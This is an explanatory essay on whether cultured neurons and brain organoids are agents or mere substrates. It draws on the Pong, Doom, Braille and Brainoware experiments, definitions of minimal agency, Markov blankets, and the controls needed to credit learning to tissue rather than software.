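# Are neurons agents or only the material of agents? Where agency begins in living tissue and machines

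## What it means to call neurons an agent or a substrate

An agent is a system that initiates its own actions on its surroundings in pursuit of goals or norms. A substrate is the material in which a process or system exists. Biologists, philosophers and engineers have used both words for neurons, the signalling cells of the nervous system. The choice between them matters more now that laboratories can keep neurons alive outside any body and connect them to computers. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew layers of mouse and human neurons on chips, sent them electrical signals representing the ball's position in the arcade game Pong, and let the cells' activity move the paddle. They reported that rallies grew longer within minutes.

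It is hard to say what, if anything, was playing. Each neuron was in contact only with its neighbours and nearby electrodes. The whole layer of cells is a better candidate, but it couldn't move anything without the chip and the software, and the people who built the apparatus had decided what would count as a hit. Perhaps nothing was playing, just as nothing plays when a marble runs through a maze. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Brett Kagan says that a newer culture, which controls the shooter Doom, is not an animal: "It's a system." That is true, but every agent is also a system, so it doesn't settle whether the culture is an agent.

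### Cells, chips and loops

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When these signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a longer fibre called the axon to junctions with other cells. These junctions grow stronger or weaker with use, which changes how the neurons later respond. Neuroscientists call such lasting changes plasticity.

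A neural culture consists of living neurons that researchers grow in a dish, usually as a flat layer on electrodes. The neurons may come from the brains of rodent embryos, or from human blood or skin cells that technicians turn into stem cells and then into neurons. *Playing Brains*, an ethical study of the Pong experiment, gives a figure of roughly a million cells per chip. The commercial units that Scientific American describes hold about 800,000 and keep them alive for up to six months. The cells in a culture depend on nutrients and upkeep from outside.

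A brain organoid is a three-dimensional cluster of neural cells, grown from stem cells, that develops some features of brain tissue. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025) compares this development with that of heart tissue. Stem cells directed to become heart tissue arrange themselves into a structure that begins to beat, and those directed to become neural tissue arrange themselves into one that resembles parts of a developing brain. An organoid is structurally more like a brain than a flat culture is, but neither has a body.

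An electrode array connects the neurons to the computer. This chip records the neurons' activity and stimulates them electrically. A software encoder turns events in the game into stimulation, and a decoder turns recorded activity into moves. In the Pong set-up, eight electrodes carried the position of the ball, while activity in two kinds of "motor region" moved the paddle up or down. The experimenters chose which regions meant "up" and which meant "down", and nothing in the cells determined that choice.

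The whole arrangement is a closed loop, in which the tissue's activity changes an environment and the result returns to the tissue as new stimulation. In an open loop, the tissue still receives signals, but its activity doesn't change them. Kagan and colleagues hold that a closed loop gives a culture a kind of embodiment because it separates inside from outside and provides feedback on the effects of the culture's activity.

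A loop of this sort also makes it hard to tell how much the neurons contribute to the performance, because some of it may come from the software. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, pointed to a note in which Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the Doom interface, warned that his decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head". A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its output from its input, so the worry is that conventional code learns to play the game while the neurons contribute little.

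### Three senses of "substrate"

In the plainest sense, a substrate is what a thing is made of. Neurons are the substrate of a brain, and molecules are the substrate of a neuron. A thing can persist while its material changes. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that an organism constantly replaces its atoms, and they take the organism to be the pattern of activity that persists. Being a substrate doesn't rule out being an agent. The people who make up a committee, for example, are agents whether or not the committee is one.

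"Substrate" can also mean a medium that something else uses. Engineers have this in mind when they speak of "wetware" or of harnessing the computational power of neurons. Something used in this way can still be an agent, though its agency may concern something other than the use. A horse that turns a millstone has aims of its own, but grinding flour isn't one of them. Neurons could similarly be agents in whatever they do to stay alive and only a medium for playing Pong. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) makes this idea precise by treating a system as an agent only for a particular coupling with a particular environment.

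In a third sense, the word refers to a part that lacks some property of the whole. van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, rely on this contrast when they object to saying that cells in a dish play, learn or get drunk. They consider such talk a mereological fallacy, an error about parts and wholes. As the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker put it, psychological words apply to a human being or another animal as a whole and make no sense when applied to its brain, let alone to a piece of neural tissue.

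Only this last sense can contradict the claim that neurons are agents, and whether it does depends on which property neurons are said to lack. If that property is agency itself, the contradiction is complete. If it is consciousness, or an understanding of Pong, a neuron might lack it and still be a very simple agent. The charge of fallacy does not establish which properties are missing, either. One cannot infer that a cell is an agent because the animal is, but some properties do belong to both (a cell in a living animal is alive), and one has to examine the cell to find out. Bennett and Hacker would answer that no examination is needed where the words are psychological, so part of the dispute is whether "agent" is a psychological word.

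Barandiaran and colleagues even use the two terms together. They complain that engineers who want to build rational, emotional or conscious machines take for granted an "unproblematic" substrate for those properties, namely an agent.

### The conditions of minimal agency

The word "agent" has many meanings. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) lists chemical agents, which are substances that cause reactions, economic agents, which make decisions, and the many kinds of software that companies now sell as agents. Barandiaran and colleagues looked for what the serious scientific uses of the word have in common. They began by describing an agent, in terms meant to be uncontroversial, as a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. From this description they drew three conditions for agency,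 each necessary and together sufficient.

An agent must have **individuality**, meaning that it distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to define its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell needs no such observer because it produces its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. But holding together is not enough for agency. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposed a measure on which something is an entity when each of its parts makes the others more probable, and noted that a soap bubble also has this property.

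**Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be a source of activity, where a passive thing merely undergoes it. One could try to define this by energy, so that the agent is whichever side pays for the movement, but a gliding bird lets the wind pay. Statistics do not settle it either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off one follow nearly the same path, and the difference lies in a split second before the drop. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry as modulation:

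dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because agent and environment affect each other under a set of conditions Q. The third breaks the symmetry because, for some interval T, the agent's own state changes p, a subset of those conditions. The diver's muscles change the conditions under which body and world interact, and gravity produces the rest of the movement. The weak point, which the three concede, is that a modeller can often choose freely whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

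Agency requires **normativity**, which means that things can go well or badly for the system itself, and not only for an observer. A bacterium can fail to reach food, which affects its survival, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Five cases from the 2009 paper show how the conditions come apart:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
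| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Whether something is an agent depends on the interaction. A kitten is an agent when it stalks a string, but not when its mother warms it. Similarly, neurons may be active in one respect and passive in another.

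Later writers often list adaptation separately. The 2009 account included it in normativity, but *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) separates the two and defines adaptation by whether, and how much, a system's inputs influence its outputs. An agent then has to meet four conditions: it has a boundary, produces its own activity, adapts to consequences, and has its own goals.

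All four conditions can be read strictly or leniently, and much of the disagreement over cultured neurons comes from which reading is chosen. The 2009 account takes the strict reading and requires the system itself to produce its boundary and its norms, while Abel and colleagues require only that it have them. A thermostat has a casing, switches the heating, responds to the temperature and has a target, so it is at least a candidate on the lenient reading. It fails the strict reading because a factory supplied the casing and a householder set the target.

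### What minimal agency leaves out

None of these conditions requires thought. Barandiaran and colleagues call their subject minimal agency and set aside intentional and reflective agency, which they say need further conditions. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient need not represent sugar, intend to reach it or feel anything on arrival. Potter and Mitchell likewise treat an organism's power to cause its own actions as necessary but not sufficient for free will, which also involves reasoning about one's own reasons. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), debates about morality and free will usually assume the fourth of its levels of agency, and the level an observer has in mind affects what "agency" means. Calling a neuron an agent in the minimal sense therefore does not imply that it is conscious or responsible for anything.

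Researchers have repeatedly blurred this distinction through their choice of words. Kagan and colleagues said their cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience, "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not measure. According to van Till and Bunnik, other neuroscientists objected that "sentience", "intelligence" and "goal-directed behavior" misrepresented the findings.

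Some critics doubt that agency can be given a less demanding definition. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher James DiFrisco argues that the word gets its meaning from how people talk about each other's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that applying it to simple organisms tacitly attributes a kind of self-awareness to them. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies there that agency, as she uses the word, involves neither conscious desire nor intention and can be tested empirically. DiFrisco describes a real risk, but when a concept has stated conditions, we can at least identify cases that don't meet them, such as the tremor and the osmosis.

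### Seven cases for comparison

Seven cases make it easier to see what a proposed test of agency lets in.

- A **rock** rolling down a hill is the floor: a test that admits it is too weak.
- A **thermostat** corrects its course towards a target that someone else chose.
- A **bacterium** swimming towards sugar is, as *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, a widely accepted paradigm of agency with no nervous system.
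- **One neuron** is about as self-contained as the bacterium in its chemistry, with a membrane that it builds and repairs, but it normally lives inside a body that feeds it.
- A **culture** has many neurons and no body.
- An **animal**, such as the mouse whose embryos supply the cells, is an agent on almost anyone's account.
- A **trained program**, whose behaviour comes from learning and not from rules that a programmer wrote out, can learn the same game with no living part.

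If controlling a paddle were enough for agency, both the program and the neuron culture would have it. Anyone who grants agency only to the culture needs a reason other than its performance in the game.

### Four positions

*Only the whole is an agent.* Potter and Mitchell argue that an organism's actions come from its integrated activity, so one cannot single out a component as the real cause. On this view, a bacterium is an agent because it is a whole organism, while a neuron, though larger and more elaborate, is ordinarily only a part. It is less clear how the view applies to cultured neurons, which have been removed from the organism and kept alive.

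On one view, each cell is a small agent, and larger agents are made of smaller ones. The Quanta Magazine essay gives the example of a white blood cell chasing a bacterium, where it is hard not to see an attempt to do something. A white blood cell is as much a part of a body as a neuron is. In the same essay, the philosopher Samir Okasha suggests that "agency" here may be only a grander name for flexible behaviour, and that organisms may merely act as if they were agents.

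Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agency requires self-maintenance, meaning that a system produces and repairs the parts and conditions on which its own existence depends. They do not count a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside, which excludes thermostats. Their view does not automatically rule out neuron cultures, because they allow that patterns of neural activity or habits of behaviour, and not only metabolisms, might sustain themselves in the relevant way.

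*Agency depends on a functional test or on the observer's frame.* On this view, what a system is made of doesn't matter in itself, and a neuron, a culture and a program are all judged the same way. Some who hold this view hope for a test with a definite result. Abel and colleagues think the result always depends on a reference frame, meaning the boundary, variables, goals and relevant changes that an observer chooses beforehand. If they are right, one observer can call the Pong culture an agent and another can call it a component of a larger device without either necessarily being wrong about the cells.

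## Drawing the boundary around the cell, the culture or the whole apparatus

To test whether something is an agent, we must first say where it begins and ends. For a living animal, the skin is usually a good enough boundary. A culture on a chip has no skin, and because it is linked to a computer, we could draw the boundary in several places. Each choice changes what counts as an input or an output, and therefore what, if anything, the system does.

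### One loop, four boundaries

The Doom demonstration is a useful example because its code is public. In February 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs released a video in which about 200,000 human neurons appeared to control the game's main character. The cells lived on a CL1, the company's commercial unit. Sean Cole published his code as *doom-neuron* under the username SeanCole02, and its documentation site, DOOM Neuron, describes the loop step by step.

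The game supplies the character's health, ammunition and position, the positions of up to five enemies, and a shrunken image of the screen. The encoder, an artificial neural network, converts all this into a frequency and a strength of stimulation for each of eight electrodes. The neurons respond, and the CL1 counts their spikes on eight groups of electrodes. The decoder uses those eight counts to select one of 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting. The game carries out the move, and the cycle repeats ten times a second by default. A separate stream of pulses gives the cells feedback on events such as kills and injuries.

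| Boundary around | Inputs | Outputs | What would count as an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | signals from neighbouring cells, current from a nearby electrode, nutrients | spikes, chemical signals, new branches | firing or growth that starts in the cell and changes its surroundings |
| The culture | stimulation, feedback pulses, nutrients | spikes at the electrodes | a pattern of firing that alters later stimulation |
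| Culture, encoder and decoder | health, ammunition, enemies, screen image, reward | one of 54 combined moves | turning left, or shooting |
| All of these and the game | electric power, nutrients, the experimenters' settings | heat, video, log files | almost nothing, since every move is now internal |

A spike is an output of one neuron but an internal event of the culture. Shooting a demon is an output of the culture and its software together, but an internal event if the boundary also includes the game. Someone who says "the neurons shot the demon" draws the boundary around the culture but credits it with an action of the culture and software together.

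The choice of boundary also affects the other conditions for agency. If the score rises over a week, the culture and its software have adapted as a unit, whichever part changed, but the culture itself has adapted only if the cells changed. Goals are harder still to place, because the program that calculates the reward runs on the same computer as the encoder and could count as part of the player or part of the player's world.

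Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these show that agency is always relative to an observer's frame. A less drastic response is to look for a boundary in the system's own behaviour.

### Markov blankets

The best-known formal proposal of this sort comes from statistics. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who studied networks of variables that influence one another, gave the name Markov blanket to a set of variables that screens one part of a network from the rest. Write I for the internal states, E for the external states and B for the blanket. B is a Markov blanket if

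P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

The inside and the outside are independent given the blanket, which means that someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

A small invented example has one enemy, one electrode and one neuron. The enemy is on the left or the right with equal probability. The electrode pulses 90% of the time when the enemy is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. The neuron fires 80% of the time after a pulse and 20% of the time without one. Then

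P(fires | left) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(fires | right) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

P(fires | pulse, left) = P(fires | pulse, right) = 0.8

The enemy's position predicts the neuron's activity well, but it adds no information once we know whether the electrode pulsed. The electrode is therefore the Markov blanket between the neuron and the enemy.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made such blankets central to his free energy principle, a general theory of systems that persist. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In the Doom loop, the stimulation would be the sensory states and the recorded spikes the active states, so the statistical boundary would seem to match the edge of the culture.

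But the definition of a blanket fits other boundaries just as easily. When influence runs along a chain, every link in the middle screens what comes before it from what comes after. The encoder's output separates the game from the electrodes, and the voltage across a cell's membrane separates the electrode from what the voltage sets off inside the cell. Something like a blanket therefore exists at each boundary in the table, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

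Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is part of a model, and researchers use it to work out which variables they can ignore when predicting another. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its world. They argue that the mathematics supplies only Pearl blankets, and that identifying a Friston blanket requires further assumptions about which variables to include and what in the world they stand for.

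Suppose a modeller adds the Doom apparatus's feedback pulses to the example above, so that a kill triggers a second electrode. In the model, information about the enemy now also reaches the neuron through that electrode, so the first electrode alone no longer screens the neuron off from the enemy. The blanket now includes both electrodes, although nothing in the dish has changed, because the second electrode was always there and the modeller had left it out.

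Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff replied in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism* (2022) that a blanket in a model can represent a real boundary without the organism literally possessing a mathematical object. That seems right, just as a contour line can represent a real slope. But showing that a given blanket does represent a boundary takes more than a calculation of conditional independence.

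Another reply, *Embracing sensorimotor history* (2022) by Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl, corrects the mathematics. They argue that the present sensory and active states rarely separate inside from outside, because both sides retain effects of the past. An enemy that was near two seconds ago is probably still near, and the earlier pulses may have left traces in the tissue, so tissue and enemy remain correlated even when the current pulse is known. Under mild assumptions, the whole history of stimulation and response separates them.

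This makes the blanket useful for studying what the tissue contributes, a more modest purpose than finding agents. The game affects the culture only through stimulation that a computer can log, so an experimenter can compare what went into the tissue with what came out.

### Tissue as a medium

Reservoir computing is the clearest case in which the tissue contributes something without having to learn anything. An engineer feeds signals into a complicated material, the reservoir, and trains a simple program to read the result:

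r(t) = F(r(t − 1), u(t))

y(t) = W r(t)

Here u is the input, r is the state of the reservoir and y is the answer. The material fixes F, and training adjusts only the weights W. This works because a complicated medium spreads an input over many variables, which may make patterns that were hard to distinguish easy to tell apart. The reservoir's state also depends on its previous state, so it briefly retains a trace of recent inputs.

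The material need not be alive. In *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003), Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka turned recordings of the spoken words "zero" and "one" into waves on water and trained a readout to tell the two words apart by their ripples. The water contributed by transforming the signal, but it didn't recognise a word.

Brainoware, which Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University introduced in 2023, used a brain organoid in place of the water. Its task was to recognise different human speakers, according to Cincinnati Children's *Brain Organoids Power New Wave of Computer Science Innovation* (2023), and Freethink's *Cyborg computer combining AI and human brain cells really works* gives an accuracy of 78%. Its reservoir may not have been entirely fixed, because later researchers describe the organoids as improving steadily, which would mean that F changed as well as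 W.

### Reading Braille with organoids

*Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025), a University of Bristol study, used a similar division of labour and added a control that shows how much the tissue mattered. The researchers slid a robotic touch sensor across raised versions of all 26 letters and recorded each letter ten times at each of five depths, for a total of 1,300 recordings.

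The encoder followed fixed rules. It divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid, and measured four things in each region:

- the amount of contact, which set the number of pulses (4 to 10)
- how long the contact lasted, which set the length of each pulse phase (50 to 300 microseconds)
- when contact peaked, which set the delay before stimulation (up to 4 milliseconds)
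- how much contact varied over time, which set the strength of the current (4 to 20 microamperes)

After each letter, the researchers counted the spikes at each of the eight electrodes for half a second, leaving out the first 10 milliseconds because the stimulation contaminates the recording. They gave the eight counts to a support vector machine, a standard program that learns boundaries between categories from labelled examples. Guessing would be right 3.85% of the time. With counts from a single organoid, the classifier was right between 57% and 67% of the time, depending on the organoid, with an average of 61%. When the researchers sent the same stimulation to three organoids and gave the classifier all 24 counts, it was right 83% of the time.

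Liu and colleagues then removed the tissue and trained the same kind of classifier directly on the 32 numbers describing each stimulation pattern. It scored 82%, so the encoder had already put nearly everything needed to identify the letters into the pulses. This is expected, because the tissue received information about the letter only through the stimulation, and no later stage could add more. The extra point could reflect chance or a format that suits the classifier slightly better. A single organoid, read through eight counts, lost much of the information in the pulses.

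The organoids seemed to offer protection against noise. When the researchers corrupted half the channels in four different ways, accuracy from the stimulation pattern fell to between 55% and 67%, while accuracy from the three organoids' responses stayed between 68% and 83%. But the researchers added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never received a noisy letter. Three organoids also supply three partly redundant responses, whereas the comparison used one copy of the stimulation pattern. A fairer test would give the classifier three separately corrupted copies, or the outputs of three artificial reservoirs.

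The organoids did more than relay signals. The tissue imposed its own mapping on them, and firmer contact in one region did not always produce more spikes at the matching electrode. But the loop was open, so the organoids received no feedback on the classifier's answers. The researchers present the work as a study of encoding and decoding, not as a test of learning. In this experiment, letter recognition belongs to the classifier with its encoder, and the tissue was a medium between them.

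### Which part learned to play Doom

The Doom system is a closed loop, and its makers claim that the neurons learned. In Geo.tv's *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026), Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs recalls that the cells at first walked into walls and shot at them, but that "eventually they started targeting the enemies more regularly and correctly." Several parts of the loop change, and any of them could have produced this improvement.

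According to DOOM Neuron, the encoder and the decoder's weights are both trainable by default. The software adjusts them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It plays 2,048 steps and uses a third network to estimate which choices turned out better than expected. It then makes those choices more likely, limiting the size of each change. The encoder chooses patterns of stimulation, and the decoder chooses moves in the game. So the encoder can learn which pulses tend to make these particular neurons fire in a way that the decoder will turn into a shot.

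Cortical Labs has described the arrangement differently. In PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom*, its chief technology officer, David Hogan, gives the example of a demon on the left of the screen causing electrodes to stimulate the left side of the culture. Under a fixed rule like that, the cells would have to link seeing a demon to responding to it, whereas a trained encoder can make that link before any neuron fires. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* similarly suggests that the culture may be little more than an unreliable game controller, because the algorithm has eight outputs with which to produce seven basic actions.

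Cole anticipated the objection in the project's README. He says the decoder in the video was linear and had no bias terms, so it had no built-in preference for any move and depended entirely on the spikes. His warning that the decoder might become a policy head referred to a more powerful one, which he had tested on random spikes. He also built in two controls, or ablations, which replace the real spike counts with zeros or with random numbers. He reports that there was no learning with either.

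Buntz writes that under these ablations "the game still plays", which need not be a contradiction, because a character can keep moving without getting any better.

Both controls can show that useful signals pass through the neurons, but neither can show that the neurons learned. The linear decoder scores the 54 moves by calculating W n, where n stands for the eight spike counts. When every count is zero, every score is zero, and the program picks a move at random whatever the encoder does. Random counts also prevent anything the encoder has learned about the enemies from reaching the decoder. If eight copper wires connected the encoder to the decoder in place of the culture, cutting them would have the same effect, even though the copper had learned nothing.

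A better control stops the software from learning. SeanCole02 writes that he froze the encoder's weights during testing "and still observed improvements in the reward." This is the strongest evidence that the tissue contributes, but he gives no figures and does not say whether he also froze the decoder. If the decoder was still training, it could account for the improvement.

| Control | What it could establish | Evidence for Doom |
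|---|---|---|
| Replace spikes with zeros or random numbers | that useful signals pass through the tissue | reported, no figures |
| Freeze the encoder only | that the tissue or the decoder improves | reported, no figures |
| Freeze encoder and decoder | that the tissue changes in a useful way | none reported |
| Also make feedback unrelated to play | that the feedback causes the change | none reported |
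| Run the algorithm without cells | that the tissue helps performance | reported, no figures |

The last control has produced conflicting accounts. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone, and Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'* repeats the company's claim that the hybrid reached its level faster than silicon-based systems. Cognitive Wonderland found no published comparison and suggests that the algorithm would probably do better with direct control. Even if the hybrid clearly outperformed the algorithm, that wouldn't show that the cells had learned, because an unchanging reservoir can also help a program by transforming its signals or retaining traces of recent ones. The DOOM Neuron documentation includes a table in which rewards rise with real spikes and stay flat without them, but these are expected outcomes,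 not measurements.

Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, says in Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom* that the culture is being used as "a material that can process information in very special ways". The published evidence on Doom supports that description, but not the description of the culture as a learner with a goal.

### Holding the software still

Kagan and his colleagues at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute have since written down what a cleaner test requires. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe any such system as three functions in a row:

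y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the task's information, e the encoder, b the biological network, d the decoder and y the output. Each function has its own adjustable parameters. In the Braille study, only the classifier, which is part of d, learned. In Doom, e and d learned, and b may have changed too. Zhou and colleagues hold e and d fixed during each learning phase of their navigation experiment, so any adaptation must occur in b. Even then, the final performance is partly due to the person or program that chose a good encoder beforehand.

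*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to a simple recognition task on a CL1. The group, at the Dresden University of Technology, shrank images of handwritten zeros and ones to sixteen pixels and assigned each pixel to an electrode. They first recorded the culture's responses without feedback and trained a classifier on them. Then they stopped training the classifier and began giving the cells feedback. The cells received a tenth of a second of rapid, regular pulses after a correct answer and four seconds of slow pulses after a wrong one.

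The group tried five pairings of encoder and decoder. In the best pairing, accuracy was 91.9% before feedback and 95.6% with it. In the other four it fell, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1%. Only the software had learned before feedback began, so at most 3.7 percentage points of the best score could reflect learning by the cells. That gain comes from the best of 55 sessions, all on a single culture, and the group reports no sessions in which the feedback was unrelated to the answers. Chance or a lucky drift in the tissue could have produced it. The falls in accuracy suggest that living tissue can change under a fixed decoder without getting better at anything. When the group moved from two digits to four, the best accuracy was 50.6%.

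The tissue itself can be given some credit, because cultures and organoids respond differently to different patterns of stimulation, transform those patterns in their own ways, and change their responses over time. Reading Braille letters and playing Doom, including any improvement at Doom, should be credited to the combined systems. Learning by the tissue could explain the small gain in Dresden and the rewards Cole saw with a frozen encoder, but neither result rules out other explanations. The Pong experiments provide more direct evidence about the culture, because the rules linking ball, cells and paddle were not trained along with the neurons.

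## Whether neurons act or only react

An agent has to be a source of activity. Many neurons fire without being triggered by their neighbours or an electrode, so we can't trace every spike to something outside the cell. Whole cultures of neurons also fire without outside stimulation. Whether this makes them agents depends on what activity needs to count as action.

### Firing without input

Some neurons, known as pacemakers, keep firing after an experimenter has cut or blocked their connections to other cells. They can do this because a neuron maintains different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) on the two sides of its membrane. A pump in the membrane uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. When channels for one kind of ion open, those ions flow back and pull the voltage across the membrane towards a particular value. For ions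 with a single positive charge, at body temperature, it is roughly

E = 61.5 millivolts × log₁₀(concentration outside / concentration inside)

Potassium is typically about 28 times as concentrated inside the cell as outside, which gives −89 millivolts. Sodium is about 12 times as concentrated outside, which gives +66. The voltage V then changes according to

C dV/dt = −Σ g (V − E)

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, g measures how easily each kind of ion can pass, and the sum is over all kinds of ion. After a spike, some of a pacemaker's channels let positive ions leak in, so the voltage slowly rises. At the threshold, sodium channels open in large numbers and produce the next spike. Potassium channels then bring the voltage down, and the slow rise starts again.

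If the pump stops, the concentrations gradually even out. Their ratio approaches 1, whose logarithm is zero, so every E moves to zero and nothing drives another spike. A pacemaker therefore needs fuel, as a bacterium does, but it can fire without an incoming signal.

A neuron's rhythm may still depend partly on other cells. In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008) used a large set of recordings from isolated invertebrate neurons to build a model based on equations of this kind. They found the neurons varied more in isolation than in the intact circuit.

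### Bursts in a dish

Cultures also become active without stimulation. According to Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, neurons in a young culture fire more or less independently. As connections form, they begin to fire together in bursts that spread through the network.

The review describes a study by Yada and colleagues, who followed this change with dense electrode arrays. They recorded spontaneous activity 4, 7 and 16 days after placing the cells in the dish and measured the sizes of "avalanches", which are cascades of firing separated by silence. On day 4 the sizes followed an exponential distribution, in which large avalanches are extremely rare. By day 7 there were two common sizes, small and very large. By day 16 the sizes followed a power law, in which avalanches of every size occur and large ones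 are uncommon but not extremely rare. For example, an avalanche of size 100 is about 8,000 times less likely than one of size 10 under an exponential distribution with a typical size of 10, but about 32 times less likely under a power law with an exponent of 1.5.

Yada and colleagues proposed that excitatory connections start out weak and that, as they strengthen, activity can sweep across the whole network without any neuron having to lead. In their explanation, the culture later loses some connections while inhibition comes to balance excitation. In another study covered by the review, Orlandi and colleagues argued that the wiring concentrates the random firing of individual cells at certain sites, where it becomes strong enough to set off a burst.

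So a burst can begin inside the culture but may still be an indirect reaction to conditions in the dish. Zierenberg and colleagues attribute the bursting to a lack of input. Neurons in a brain receive signals constantly, while those in a standard culture receive very few. Cells adjust their sensitivity to the amount of input they get (homeostatic plasticity), and a network with little input becomes so sensitive that small fluctuations can trigger bursts. If this is right, prolonged weak stimulation should make the bursting less dominant.

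The statistics of the bursts also do not show that a culture acts. This kind of power-law behaviour is usually called self-organised criticality, and physicists first described it in a model of a sandpile, where one added grain may move a few others or start a landslide. A sandpile does not act on its own behalf, even though its internal dynamics are elaborate.

### Clocks and radioactive atoms

An electronic oscillator makes the same point about the single neuron. In a simplified pacemaker, the voltage climbs from a reset value towards a final value that lies above the threshold, and the time between spikes is

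T = τ ln[(V_final − V_reset) / (V_final − V_threshold)]

With τ = 50 milliseconds and voltages of −45, −70 and −50 millivolts, T is 50 × ln 5, or about 80 milliseconds, so the cell fires roughly twelve times a second. The same formula describes a simple blinking light in which a battery charges a capacitor through a resistor until a switch empties it, except that the resistor and capacitor determine τ. If regular activity without a trigger were enough for agency, the light would be an agent too.

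A radioactive source is even more independent of its surroundings. It has no battery, and its atoms decay at a rate that heat, pressure and chemistry barely affect. However long an atom has already lasted, the probability that it survives another time t is e^(−λt), where λ is fixed for each kind of atom. This independence is why the source isn't an agent, because, as Potter and Mitchell put it, the environment should influence what an agent does without determining it.

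Bacteria have what both cases lack. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles, even where food is evenly spread. When food concentration rises along its path, it tumbles less often and so keeps going in the same direction for longer. Tumbling alone is no more an action than radioactive decay is. It becomes part of an action because the cell's state changes how often the cell tumbles, which affects where it ends up and whether it survives.

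Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé set a weaker requirement for agency in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024). They identify agency with the intrinsic activity of living organisms and hold that there is no life without it. If we apply this to cells, a neuron qualifies by being alive, but so does a skin cell, and we still don't know which feature of life separates their activity from the oscillator's. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), Soto and Sonnenschein attribute the difference to origin. They hold that when a machine seems to express agency, it reflects the agency of the people who made it. That fits the blinking light, but it can't be the whole answer, because uranium isn't an agent either and nobody made it.

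### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Potter and Mitchell offer a longer list of requirements, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. They use the list to defend the claim that an organism can cause its own actions against three rival claims: that the environment causes them, that some part of the organism does, or that the smallest physical components do.

- **Thermodynamic autonomy**: the system has a physical boundary and does work to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
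- **Persistence**: it lasts long enough to have effects. A rock lasts because it is hard, whereas an organism lasts by continually rebuilding itself.
- **Endogenous activity**: it starts some of its behaviour from within.
- **Holistic integration**: its parts depend on each other so much that no one part can take the credit. The pathway from a bacterium's food receptor to its flagellum looks like a simple chain, but the cell's metabolic state alters how the chain works.
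- **Low-level indeterminacy**: the exact physical state of its smallest components doesn't fix what happens next. Potter and Mitchell base this on quantum physics.
- **Multiple realisability**: many different microscopic states have the same effect, so the larger pattern is what makes the difference.
- **Historicity**: evolution and learning have shaped it, which explains why it responds to a signal as it does.
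- **Agent-level normativity**: the norms belong to the whole system and not to its parts.

Neurons illustrate multiple realisability. Suppose a neuron has 100 equally strong inputs and fires when at least ten are active together. About 17 trillion different sets of ten inputs would make it fire. The neuron still fires if one set of ten is swapped for another, but not if only nine inputs are active. It therefore makes sense to say that the number of active inputs caused the spike, even though some particular set was active at the time.

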